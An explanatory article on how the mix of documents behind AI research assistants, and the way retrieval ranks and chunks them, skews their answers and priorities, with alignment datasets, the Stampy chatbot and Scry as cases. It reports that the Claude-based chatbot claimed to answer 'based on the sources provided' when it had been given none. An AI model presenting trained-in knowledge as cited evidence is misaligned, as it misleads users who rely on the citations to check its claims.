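# How the literature an AI research assistant draws on shapes its judgments, with AI alignment as the main example

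## How a collection of documents becomes an AI assistant's judgment

An AI research assistant is a language model, usually with search tools, that finds, summarises and judges research for a user. It draws on the text its developers trained it on and the documents it fetches while answering. When one kind of writing dominates these sources, the answers can lean the same way, and a user who sees only the finished answer is unlikely to notice.

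AI alignment is a good main example because of where its researchers publish. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes the field's aim as building AI systems that "behave in line with human intentions and values", and says that the field has a shared goal but no shared methodology. A robotics experiment, a mathematical essay about idealised agents and a proposal for regulating laboratories can all count as alignment research, and they often appear in different places. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, found that theoretical work tended to go on the Alignment Forum, a curated discussion site, and applied work on arXiv, a server where computer scientists post preprints, which are papers made public before or without peer review. Laboratories also publish technical reports on their own websites. A group announced only in 2026, in *An alignment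 journal: coming soon*, that it was setting up a peer-reviewed journal for the field.

Forums and preprints spread work quickly, which is what the Alignment Forum's founders wanted. According to the encyclopedia entry *AI Alignment Forum*, they launched the site in October 2018 so that established researchers could discuss current ideas and newcomers could join in. But work shared this way is checked unevenly. The new journal's organisers write in *An alignment journal: features and policies* that expert review of any depth often reaches only the most popular work. Unreviewed work can still become widely used. Of the 195 safety benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) catalogued in *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), 36% exist only as preprints, and one of these, AdvBench, has more than 2,600 citations. Checking after publication also looks limited. In a pilot study for *Epistemic Norms for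 AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), the coders found no independent verification in any alignment paper they examined, although the papers stated their own limitations well.

### Trained-in knowledge and retrieval

Trained-in knowledge is the information a model can produce without looking anything up. During training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and each error shifts its numerical weights a little. An argument that appears in hundreds of posts, papers and comment threads shifts the weights many times, while one that appears in a single workshop paper may leave almost nothing to recall. The model does not store the documents as files, and it usually cannot trace an opinion back to the documents behind it. Its trained-in knowledge stops at the date when its developers gathered the text.

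Retrieval means fetching documents from a corpus, the collection the assistant can search, and giving them to the model before it answers. The corpus may be a few thousand hand-picked papers or most of the open web. Retrieved documents have authors, dates and links, so a user can check them. A developer can also remove some of them and see whether and how the answer changes, which is far harder to do with text the model was trained on.

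A model with search tools still relies on what it learned in training to word its searches, choose which results to open and decide how much to trust them. An assistant that learned about alignment mostly from forum posts will probably search using the forum's vocabulary, and so find more forum posts.

### One question, followed from corpus to summary

In a hypothetical example, an AI research assistant draws on 100 documents: 60 forum posts, 30 preprints and 10 journal articles. A user asks whether training a language model on human ratings makes the model flatter its users, which researchers call sycophancy.

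The people who assembled that corpus decided which sites to copy, which file formats to read and what counted as alignment before the user typed anything. Their earlier choices can also influence later ones. For example, Kirchner and colleagues trained a classifier on the papers they already had and used it to pick more from the preprint server, which saves a great deal of labour but also favours new papers that resemble the old. Suppose an expert reads all 100 documents and finds 20 that are relevant to the question: 8 posts, 8 preprints and 4 journal articles. Those 20 are the candidate pool, the full set of relevant documents against which one can compare an assistant's selection.

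Real collections are too large for anyone to read through like this, so software ranks the documents. In a common method, dense retrieval, an encoder (itself a small language model) turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and does the same to the question. Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the question q and the document d:

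cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

If each vector had two numbers instead of hundreds, the question's vector might be (0.8, 0.6). A forum post at (0.6, 0.8) would then have a similarity score of 0.96, a preprint at (1, 0) would score 0.80, and a journal article at (0, 1) would score 0.60. All three might report the same finding in different words.

The encoder's similarity scores depend on its training. Developers give it pairs of a question and a passage that answers it, and adjust it until matching pairs score higher than mismatched ones. This training can also bias it toward certain writing styles. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, isolated one such bias. They mixed human-written passages from a scientific test set with versions that the language model Llama 2 had reworded without changing the meaning. Contriever, one of the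 encoders they tested, initially ranked a relevant human-written passage first for 27.7% of the test queries and a reworded one first for 22.7%. After further training on MS MARCO, a general-purpose set of search questions, the figures for the same passages were 24.0% and 31.0%.

Xion and Nejdl also list earlier findings that encoders of this type favour passages for their length, the position of the matching term and formal style. They did not compare forum posts with papers, so we can only guess at the direction of any effect in an alignment corpus. A preference for formal prose would favour the preprints, though a question in forum jargon would probably move the posts up the ranking. The invented case assumes that the jargon has the larger effect and that the ten highest-ranked documents are 6 posts, 3 preprints and 1 journal article.

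The assistant then opens five of the ten, stopping there because reading takes time and costs money. It skips the journal article, which is behind a paywall, so it has read 4 posts and 1 preprint. Summarising shifts the mix back towards the preprint, which contains an experiment with numbers, whereas the posts are mostly argument. Of the ten claims in the finished answer, 6 come from the preprint and 4 from the posts.

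| Stage | Forum posts | Preprints | Journal articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Candidate pool (relevant documents) | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Ten highest-ranked | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Opened | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Claims in the answer | 4 | 6 | 0 |

The posts' share falls from 60% to 40%, rises to 60% and then 80%, and falls back to 40%. Someone who compared only the corpus with the answer would miss most of these changes and could not tell where the journal articles dropped out.

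### The answer, the stated confidence and the priorities

A lopsided mix can skew three different outcomes, and an assistant may do well on one and badly on another.

The clearest example is the answer itself. Suppose three of the four relevant journal articles report that the flattery fades when the raters are experts in the subject, and none of the posts mention this. The assistant's "yes" then leaves out an important condition, even though every claim in the answer has a source.

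Stated confidence is how sure the assistant sounds, whether it gives a percentage or writes that "most researchers agree". Suppose the assistant opens one preprint and four posts, and three of the posts only discuss the preprint. All five documents point to "yes", but they contain only two independent pieces of evidence. If the odds start even and each independent piece doubles them, two pieces bring them to 4 to 1, or 80%. Counting all five documents as independent would give 32 to 1, or 97%, which is too confident even if "yes" is the right answer.

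The assistant's priorities show in which problems it lists first, which papers it recommends to a newcomer, and which method it would try next. These priorities can be badly skewed even if everything the assistant says is true. One cause is the Matthew effect, the tendency of already well-known work to gain further attention. The sociologist Robert Merton named it in 1968 after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about more going to those who already have. Suppose two equally good papers have 60 and 40 citations, and an assistant's recommendations lead to 100 new ones. If it recommends each paper in proportion to its citations, the ratio stays at 60 to 40. If it always recommends the more cited paper, the totals become 160 and 40, and the next model trains on text that reflects the wider gap. Well-known work can also be better work. AdvBench may have its 2,600 citations because it is useful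 or because it was early, and the citation count alone isn't enough to tell which.

Some evidence shows how a literature steers the priorities of AI systems that do alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of AI agents to reduce ten known faults in small language models. Four agents first wrote a survey of the literature. Five more then read the survey, searched the web, chose a method, trained the small model with it and received a score, and they repeated this for up to 48 hours. Across all runs, the agents proposed 1,601 methods. Against sycophancy, 98% of the proposals used one approach, in which the small model learns from its own non-flattering answers. Against power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues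 attribute this convergence to "the dominant literature".

That explanation is plausible, but Chen and colleagues did not test it by varying the mix of papers in the survey, and the popular methods may simply be the good ones. The agents also moved away from their usual training method when another scored better, as they did on jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful compliance) and on concealed uncertainty. Chen and colleagues did try removing the literature review in a run on sycophancy. The agents then closed 20.7% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 29.4% when they had the review. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference is only weak evidence that the supplied documents matter beyond what the agents learned in training. These agents could also use a score to correct their choices, which an assistant advising on which research agenda to fund cannot do.

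More of these choices now fall to AI systems. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes ways to track how much of a laboratory's research AI performs. Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a Reuters story carried by KSL. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, explains that at this level of the rating scale the AI does most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise. Claude models did the rating themselves. The figure covers AI research in general, not just alignment.

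### Choosing a reference point

Calling a selection biased requires saying what an unbiased one would look like, and the same answer can pass by one standard and fail by another. In the invented example, posts supply 4 of the answer's 10 claims. That is too few compared with the whole corpus, where posts make up 60%, but exactly right compared with the candidate pool, where they make up 40%. A third standard could be the documents that contain original evidence. In the example, the expert identifies ten of these among the 20 relevant documents: 1 post, 6 preprints and 3 journal articles. By that standard, posts supply four times as many claims as they should, preprints supply the right number, and journal articles supply none when they should supply 3.

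All of these standards have drawbacks. The whole corpus reflects what its builders managed to collect. The candidate pool depends on somebody's judgment of relevance and takes a lot of reading. A standard based on evidence comes closest to what most users want, but the experts who apply it learned the field from the same literature. In alignment, they would also have to weigh experiments against proofs and conceptual arguments.

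Giving each type of publication an equal third doesn't help either. If most theory is on the forum, as Kirchner and colleagues found, an assistant that cuts forum posts back to a third also cuts theory, good and bad alike. A question about the mathematical foundations of agency probably should bring up mostly forum posts, because people have done that work there. But a selection with a sensible mix of publication types can still rest on a few people's work. In the group of articles that Kirchner and colleagues labelled "alignment foundations", one researcher, Stuart Armstrong, wrote or co-wrote 154 of 988.

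Kirchner and colleagues faced the same difficulty, because they analysed only the forum and the preprint server. They acknowledged that this might leave out some lines of research, but thought a strong bias unlikely, since authors cross-post or announce a substantial share of blog posts and reports on the forum. This is a fair defence for writers with some tie to the forum, but it does not cover a philosopher who publishes on the same problems in journals and has never posted there.

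## The Alignment Research Dataset and the AISafety.info chatbot

In 2022, Kirchner and colleagues collected much more than the two sources they analysed. Their 6,062 documents on alignment consisted of 2,138 Alignment Forum posts, 707 hand-picked arXiv papers, 1,326 blog entries, 582 wiki pages, 494 transcripts, 420 newsletter summaries, 372 reports and 23 books. For comparison, they also gathered 28,252 posts from LessWrong, a much larger discussion site with many of the same writers, along with 1,679 general AI papers and 1,000 papers on quantum physics.

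The team judged whether each blog was relevant and then copied everything on it, which shaped some of the dataset's proportions. Qualia Computing, a blog about consciousness, supplied 278 entries, while the blog of DeepMind's safety researchers supplied 10. The largest number, 479, came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations. DeepMind's papers on arXiv make up for some of the difference, but an assistant that gave every blog entry equal weight would still misrepresent who works on alignment.

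### A classifier that reversed the proportions

At this stage forum posts outnumbered arXiv papers by three to one. The yearly number of arXiv papers fell steeply after 2019 while forum posts kept rising, and Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their own list was the cause. They had started from a 2020 bibliography and added other reading lists, a newsletter and papers they knew of. Anyone who took the list at face value would have concluded that alignment researchers were giving up on preprints.

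To find the missing papers, the team trained a classifier. An encoder called SPECTER turned each paper's title and abstract into a vector of 768 numbers. The classifier, a logistic regression, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and converts the total z into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The team set the weights so that the 707 hand-picked papers would score high and the 1,679 general AI papers would score low. The comparison was demanding because the general papers all came from the hand-picked papers' reference lists. On the 20% of papers held back for testing, the classifier reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.75, which means that a randomly drawn alignment paper scores higher than a randomly drawn general paper 75% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The classifier also reliably rejected quantum physics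 and accepted Alignment Forum posts.

Kirchner and colleagues then scored every paper in arXiv's artificial intelligence section and kept those above 75%, which added 4,621 papers. They chose that cut-off by looking at how Alignment Forum posts scored and by inspecting individual papers, so the forum helped to define which preprints counted as alignment research. If none of the 707 hand-picked papers were among the 4,621, there were now 5,328 arXiv papers, about 2.5 for every forum post. If all of them were, the ratio was about 2.2 to one. Either way, this one filtering step cut the forum's share of the two-source collection from a large majority to less than a third.

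It is unclear how many of the 4,621 papers are about alignment. The 75% cut-off does not mean that three in four are, because alignment papers made up 30% of the classifier's training examples and surely make up a much smaller share of all AI papers. For example, if the section held 40,000 papers, 2,000 of them on alignment, and the cut-off let through half of the alignment papers and 5% of the rest, the selection would contain 1,000 alignment papers and 1,900 others.

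The people who later maintained the dataset had similar doubts. According to the documentation in O'Connell's *add loader script*, an early update to the public copy, they could not verify that the classifier's papers were about alignment, so they listed the unchecked papers without their text. The script, which users ran to load the data, skipped every entry without text. A chatbot built from the loaded data would have had something closer to the original mix, with forum posts clearly the largest share, whatever the published totals suggested.

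### Five clusters and a few busy authors

Kirchner and colleagues also sorted the forum posts and hand-picked papers by subject. They computed a SPECTER vector for each document, using the first two to five paragraphs of posts that had no abstract. They then grouped the documents into five clusters with k-means, which places five centres among the vectors, assigns each document to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its documents, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle. The vectors were not based on authors' names. The team chose the number of clusters and named them afterwards, partly by looking at who had written the most in each.

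| Cluster | Subject | Articles | Usual place | Share by the five most prolific authors (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | AI systems that act in an environment | 567 | arXiv | 29% |
| Alignment foundations | Formal and conceptual groundwork | 988 | Forum | 45% |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | arXiv | 13% |
| AI governance | Politics, economics and ethics of advanced AI | 383 | Forum | 18% |
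| Value alignment | Learning and respecting human preferences | 670 | Forum | 25% |

The shares in the last column are upper limits, because an article by two of the top five authors counts twice. The cluster sizes add up to 3,201, although there are only 2,845 forum posts and hand-picked papers, and Kirchner and colleagues do not explain the difference.

To compare how unevenly researchers contributed, the team used the Gini coefficient. For n researchers who wrote x₁, x₂, … xₙ articles, with an average of x̄, it is

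G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has written the same number of articles and approaches 1 when one person has written nearly all of them. Four researchers with 1, 1, 1 and 9 articles would give 0.5. The alignment foundations cluster was the most unequal of the five. Stuart Armstrong, its most prolific author, is also among the top five in agent alignment, governance and value alignment. One person's vocabulary and assumptions can therefore turn up in answers to different questions.

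An assistant without the forum would lose much of the work in the foundations, governance and values clusters. If a user asked whether an AI system could be built to accept being switched off, the assistant might find experiments with trained agents but few attempts to say what such acceptance would involve, or why an agent pursuing a goal might resist. It would also lose some history, because foundations research is the oldest part of the field and later papers borrow its terms. An assistant without arXiv could explain at length why the switch-off problem is hard, but it would miss the experiments on how real systems behave.

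Some papers that link theory to experiment may also be easy to lose. When the team added the classifier's papers to its map of the field, some fell in the gaps between foundations and agent alignment, and these could be the ones that make that link. The early public copy had no text for any of the classifier's papers that hadn't been checked.

The team named three biases that remained in its analysis. Posts and papers have different formats, which affects their vectors, so part of the apparent divide between theoretical and applied research could be a difference in writing style. Some important topics may have no documents because researchers keep dangerous information to themselves. And counting articles favours questions that are easy to write about. The cross-posting that led Kirchner and colleagues to expect no strong bias makes it less likely that the collection misses a line of research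 entirely. But it does less to ensure that each line of research is represented in proportion, because a forum post announcing a hundred-page report counts as one article, just like a post of five paragraphs.

### From the dataset to a chatbot

In 2023 three students at McGill University used the dataset to build a chatbot, in response to a $5,000 bounty for one that could guide newcomers through common misunderstandings about alignment. Their software, described in *Introducing AlignmentSearch* (Lemoine, Lemoine and Lee, 2023), cut the documents into blocks of about 220 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each question, it used dense retrieval to pick the closest blocks and passed them to ChatGPT, with instructions to answer from them and cite them. The answer linked to the original documents.

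Cutting documents into blocks changes the balance between sources again. A block holds about 130 words at the dataset's ratio of tokens to words, so a 10,000-word paper becomes about 76 blocks and a 1,000-word post becomes about 8. Even if there were three posts of that length for every paper, the papers would supply about three times as many blocks.

Each block also included its author's name and the document's title, so a user could ask for Paul Christiano's view of interpretability and get passages he wrote that don't mention his name. Including these details probably also helps authors whom users already know to ask about.

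To improve quality, Lemoine, Lemoine and Lee also removed LessWrong posts with negative karma (the site's score from readers' votes) and planned to favour a set of human-written answers from the site stampy.ai. They kept LessWrong posts unrelated to AI because these occasionally contained the perfect passage for an answer. As a result, the chatbot could draw on posts that Kirchner and colleagues had gathered only for comparison.

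The students reported a "massive boost" in quality over plain ChatGPT, but this was their own impression and they gave no measurements. One reader posted a poor answer the chatbot had given to a basic question, why people think AI is an existential risk. The answer mentioned an AI turning humans into paper clips, then noted that some people find the problem too vague or unlikely to take priority. A user would have seen a citation for each point, but both were to the same document, so the doubt had no independent source.

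StampyAI, the team of specialists and volunteers behind stampy.ai, also runs AISafety.info, a site that answers common questions about AI risk. The team launched its own prototype chatbot in December 2023. In the announcement, *AI Safety Chatbot*, markov (2023) wrote that the prototype built on AlignmentSearch and on further work on the dataset. Users could choose among three levels of difficulty, but the chatbot drew on the same passages for all three.

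According to AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, the chatbot (named Stampy after the project) serves a human-written answer from the site when one exists. Otherwise, it generates an answer from retrieved snippets and links to the sources. The site warns that the chatbot sometimes makes things up and advises users to check the sources. Checking them is a good way to catch a false claim, but it helps less with a lopsided selection of sources, because the links lead only to documents that the search has already chosen.

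The slides for *AI Safety + Alignment Q&A Chatbot* (2023), an April planning session, list accurate answers, relevant citations, language suited to the user, and the ability to hold a conversation as design aims. Balance does not seem to have been an early aim. The listed aims make sense for a beginners' site, but a chatbot could meet all of them while drawing every answer from one forum.

*Stampy chatbot usage recordings*, an internal review from 2024, describes screen recordings from June to early August, when the chatbot ran on Anthropic's model Claude. One user typed "What is instrumental convergence?", a question about why AI systems with different goals might seek similar means, such as power. The site had a human-written answer, but the chatbot generated a new one because the user had typed the question by hand. The reviewer also found replies that began "Based on the sources provided"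 when the model had received no sources. These came mostly from developers' tests, and the reviewer thought a fix had dealt with the cause. Still, the fault was serious for a tool whose main safeguard is its citations, because the replies presented knowledge from the model's training as retrieved evidence.

The reviewer found the answers to outsiders' sincere questions satisfactory, but did not compare them with the rest of the dataset. Many visits were also very short, so few users are likely to have checked the answers much themselves.

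### The warning about doom

*AI Alignment Research Dataset*, the dataset's description on the hosting site Hugging Face, cautions that LessWrong posts "have overweighted content on doom and existential risk". It gives no figures and does not specify the right weight. A reader who thinks existential risk is the main reason to study alignment might not agree that this content is overweighted.

The warning is for people who use the dataset to train language models or to fine-tune them (train an existing model further). Kirchner and colleagues had done this when they fine-tuned a model called GPT-J on the dataset for an early summarising tool. A model trained on many posts about catastrophe may reflect their outlook in answers on unrelated subjects. Retrieval carries less of this risk, because a user who asks how a particular training method works will probably get few passages about human extinction,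 however many the dataset contains.

The imbalance should matter more for a broad question, such as how worried a newcomer should be. Thousands of passages could match it, and those the search returns will tend to reflect what is most common in the corpus. Nobody appears to have measured this effect on Stampy, for example by removing the LessWrong posts and repeating the same questions.

### The public copy after 2023

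The public copy holds 14,271 documents, and its sources differ from the original's. The maintainers dropped Qualia Computing and added the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do the most good with their time or money. They also added more writing from AI laboratories, including OpenAI's research pages and Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. They take only selected LessWrong posts. According to the notes to their code, StampyAI's *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, a script checks each post's tags and removes posts without the required tags from the chatbot's index. A relevant post can therefore be left out of the index if nobody tagged it correctly.

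The file sizes in StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset* give a rough idea of the later balance. The arXiv file is 117 megabytes, about 27% of the data. The Alignment Forum (80 megabytes), LessWrong (56) and the Effective Altruism Forum (29) together make up about 38%. File sizes include things like titles and links, but they are probably a better guide than document counts for a system that searches blocks of text.

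According to Hugging Face, this copy was last updated on 16 November 2023. A maintainer wrote in 2026 that "huggingface is out of date" and that they were the main bottleneck, in a comment thread under *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a post about a separate database of papers. The notes to the code still direct users to this copy as the most current version. An assistant built on it will lack the past three years of work, and may describe a research question as open that has since been answered. The chatbot uses a separate index, which may be newer.

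The maintainer also mentioned that the code does not yet collect comments. This is a serious omission because the corpus contains so many forum posts. Reviewers normally critique a journal article before it is published, whereas objections to a forum post often appear in the comments. An assistant that retrieves only the post can repeat an argument and miss the reply that persuaded the author to abandon it.

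### Scry and the choice of sources

Scry, a search service that an independent developer released in late 2025, relies on an AI agent such as Claude to write database queries, rather than on a fixed procedure for picking passages. The user describes what they want, and the agent writes a query that can filter by source, date, author or karma. The database covers arXiv, LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum, the technology site Hacker News and an archive of tweets, among other sources. According to *Announcing Scry*, it started with more than 23 million vectors.

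The agent can also do arithmetic with vectors. One example in the announcement is a search for posts about the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX that don't have a guilty tone. Subtracting the vector for guilt as a topic from the vector for a guilty tone leaves, roughly, the tone alone. Subtracting that from the vector for FTX favours posts that may mention guilt but don't express it. A sample request in *Show LW*, another announcement by the developer, comes close to the problem in the dataset's warning. The request is for posts as serious as a well-known list of reasons to expect AI catastrophe, but preferably not both about AI and pessimistic.

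Stampy's maintainers choose its sources once for all users, while Scry's sources are chosen in each query, usually by the agent. A careful agent could take the ten best matches from each source, or run the same search with and without the forums. But an agent could also carelessly require at least 200 karma, which would exclude every unpopular post. Users can inspect the query, though those who can't read database code may not notice what it excludes.

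The comments under *Announcing Scry* include two examples of mistakes in Scry's answers. When a reader asked how well the Effective Altruism Forum represents its community, the developer asked Scry and posted the answer, which gave AI's share of tagged posts, weighted by karma, as 99%. Another reader pointed out that the four highest-rated posts of all time were about FTX, careers and health. The developer agreed and said the data was fine but Claude had made an error. In the other case, a user asked Scry which researchers' work was closest to an essay on AI training, then checked with the people it named. One replied that they had only posted a link to the paper Scry had attributed to them.

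A search through the whole database can also show that something is missing from it. *SOTA public research database search tool*, a funding proposal, argues that failing to find a document can be more valuable than finding one. A system like Stampy cannot show that a document is missing, because it returns the nearest passages even when none of them is relevant. But an empty result only shows that the database lacks a match. One early user looking for academic experts thought Scry did a decent job but was limited by searching only arXiv and a few forums. The developer has since expanded it greatly, and reported 10 billion vectors and about 500 terabytes of text by September 2026.

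## How other collections of AI safety research differ

The dataset behind Stampy began with material from forums, blogs and reading lists. Other people have collected AI safety research by following citations, reviewing every paper accepted at a few conferences, or running a classifier over a huge index of academic articles. They also disagree about what counts as AI safety. If an assistant searched only one of these collections, the leading topics and institutions it found would depend on which one.

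### Citations and conferences as filters

In 2026 a former quantitative trader who was new to AI safety used Claude to build a database of papers in the field. Claude first looked for as many safety papers and existing lists as it could find, which produced about 350 papers. The trader then gathered the about 8,000 papers that cited at least three of these, and Claude read the roughly 3,000 that it confidently classed as AI safety. The database now holds close to 4,000 papers, each with a summary and tags.

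The author acknowledges that this method under-represents blog posts and other work that isn't on arXiv, and that it is biased towards the papers it started from. It can miss even well-known technical work. When a reader asked about interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model) published on websites, the author found that the database lacked two papers from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread and everything from the online journal Distill. The three-citation rule also favours recent work, because a paper from 2020 could cite only the starting papers that existed by then. The rule excludes critics from other disciplines who cite none of the 350 starting papers, however relevant their criticism is.

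The tracker described in *How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the largest machine-learning conferences, except for NeurIPS 2026. It therefore doesn't depend on a starting list. Using titles and abstracts, a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified 2,328 of the 55,794 papers (4.2%) as AI safety. This share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

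Interpretability is the largest topic, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of agents and how they make decisions, has only 27. AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its users, has 9. AI welfare, the study of whether AI systems have interests that matter morally, has 2.

An assistant that searched only these papers might tell a newcomer that hardly anyone works on AI control. The tracker's developers warn against this kind of reading because the tracker leaves out all workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which make up a large part of safety work. They recommend treating the tracker as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research.

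Many of the conference authors also seem to come from outside the group that built the field. The developers searched the papers for links to a list of safety organisations and funders, and found one in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 but in only 150 of the 954 they could check from 2026. The forum dataset, which has a few very prolific authors, probably overlaps little with this newer group.

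### Twenty-seven papers or 988 articles

The tracker's 27 papers on agent foundations make up 1.2% of its safety papers. In the forum-heavy 2022 dataset, the "alignment foundations" cluster had 988 articles, or 31% of the articles in its five clusters.

Part of this difference comes from the categories. According to *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024), the 2022 cluster includes agent foundations, but also causal incentives (what a training set-up gives a system reason to do) and natural abstractions (the idea that different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts). The clustering method also assigned every document to one of five groups, even if it fitted none of them well. The tracker's model first classified papers as about safety or not, then assigned the safety papers to one of 17 topics. It could have put a paper on rational choice under general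 AI research if the abstract didn't mention risk.

The collections also differ in what counts as one item. A dozen forum posts may develop one line of thought, whereas a single conference paper often sums up months of work. The 2022 dataset includes work from before 2019 and ends before most of the tracker's papers came out.

Still, these differences probably don't explain the whole gap. Even if only one in ten of the 988 articles met the tracker's narrower definition, about 99 would remain, nearly four times as many as the tracker has. Much of the rest of the gap probably comes from where theorists publish. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, a forum post about the 2022 dataset, describes foundations research as "insular" and poorly connected to applied work, which fits with how rarely it appears at the big conferences.

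A second count, *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), found a similar pattern. It classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found 2,182 on safety, of which 761 were on interpretability, 37 on agent foundations and 1 on AI welfare. The agreement gives both counts some support, but they share three conferences and both used DeepSeek models, so they may also share some mistakes.

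In Silva and Oduro's data, the number of agent foundations papers at these conferences stayed about the same, at roughly 6 in 2020 and 8 in 2025. The topic's share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because the total grew from 34 to 1,282. Silva and Oduro describe the topic as having almost disappeared, and an assistant that saw only the percentages could wrongly report that researchers had given up on it.

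### Where safety ends

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research trends, uses a much broader definition of AI safety. It trained a classifier to find anything "in the ballpark" of the subject in an index of hundreds of millions of articles. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022. Prominent groups included articles on algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning (tampering with a model's training data). ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023 and listed Google, Carnegie Mellon University and Stanford as the largest producers. ETO warns that the classifier makes some false matches and that all these counts are estimates.

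The newest table, in ETO's *AI safety*, covers 2019 to 2024. Carnegie Mellon leads with 646 articles, followed by Tsinghua University with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. The highest-ranked company, apparently Google, is seventh with 363, but its articles average 199.5 citations, compared with 90.3 for Carnegie Mellon's. Google's drop from first place may partly reflect better data, since ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate records of where authors work.

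None of the ten largest producers is devoted mainly to alignment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supplied the most blog entries to the 2022 dataset, is not among them. Two of the top three are Chinese institutions, and the count probably still understates Chinese research because it omits articles published only in Chinese.

A broad definition of AI safety includes much work that its authors might call AI ethics, a field that concentrates on present harms such as discrimination. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied how separate the two communities are. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept a paper if it contained at least one of their safety or ethics keywords and a language model then judged it relevant. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 2,874 had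 only safety keywords, 2,959 had only ethics keywords, and 609 had both. They excluded preprints, partly because these haven't passed peer review and partly because many also appear as conference papers.

Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written papers together, and found that 83.1% of the links stayed inside one community. For safety researchers alone the figure was 73.5%, and for ethics researchers 68.2%. Both are lower than the overall figure because a link between the communities counts against each of them, but only once in the total. Out of 100 links, about 47 join two safety authors, 36 join two ethics authors and 17 cross the divide:

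- overall: (47 + 36) / 100 = 83%
- safety: 47 / (47 + 17) = 73%
- ethics: 36 / (36 + 17) = 68%

This calculation has no separate category for authors who have worked on both subjects, who make up 2,328 of the 4,564 authors in the network. It seems to have dropped them or assigned each of them to one side, so 83.1% may overstate the divide. The study also measured who writes with whom, so an assistant that searches by subject could still find papers from both communities. One that builds a reading list by moving from author to co-author would be more likely to stay within one community.

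| Collection | What gets in | Size | What stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-read database | Papers that cite at least three of about 350 starting papers and that Claude classed as safety | Nearly 4,000 papers | Recent arXiv papers, few blog posts |
| Conference tracker | Papers at three conferences that a model classed as safety | 2,328 papers | Interpretability, very little theory |
| Observatory's 2018–2023 count | English-language articles that a classifier placed near AI safety | About 45,000 articles | Large universities and Google |
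| Safety and ethics study | Papers at 12 conferences that passed a keyword search and a model's check | 6,442 papers | Two communities that seldom write together |

The word "safety" covers very different papers in these collections. Silva and Oduro's newer count includes 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety. Silva and Oduro, whose definition of safety centres on highly capable systems and catastrophic risk, classified only 27.3% of these papers as safety, 31.0% as reliability and 32.1% as general machine learning. The two studies' labels matched for 81.1% of ethics papers.

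Definitions like these can change an assistant's answer to a question such as whether safety researchers study racial discrimination. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers in the newer count mention race in their abstracts, and none name Black communities. Silva and Oduro argue that this reflects whose harm the field treats as catastrophic, but they acknowledge that it also results partly from the definition, which classifies most research on social bias as ethics. An assistant with only the safety papers would need the ethics papers too to find out what researchers had done about discrimination.

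### What the laboratories publish

The AI laboratories' share of this literature depends on how one credits a paper. In the conference tracker, Google DeepMind led 42 safety papers, behind MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, with 48, and the Montreal institute Mila, with 46. If one counts every paper with at least one author from the laboratory, Google DeepMind has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. Even if none of these overlapped, the three laboratories would have contributed to only about 10% of the papers. The tracker's developers estimate that they missed around a tenth of affiliations, but including those wouldn't change the laboratories' share much.

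*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. The companies produced 30% of the papers but received 60% of the citations. The study split credit for each paper among its authors, so if two of four authors worked at OpenAI, the company was credited with half a paper and half of its citations.

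Those totals cover all generative AI research. On safety and reliability alone, the sample had 383 company papers and 795 university papers before the credit was split. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for this work than any of the six universities. An assistant that ranked papers by citations would tend to put laboratory work first, even though the universities wrote about twice as many papers. The sample leaves out most of the field, including Tsinghua, so it doesn't measure the laboratories' share of all safety research.

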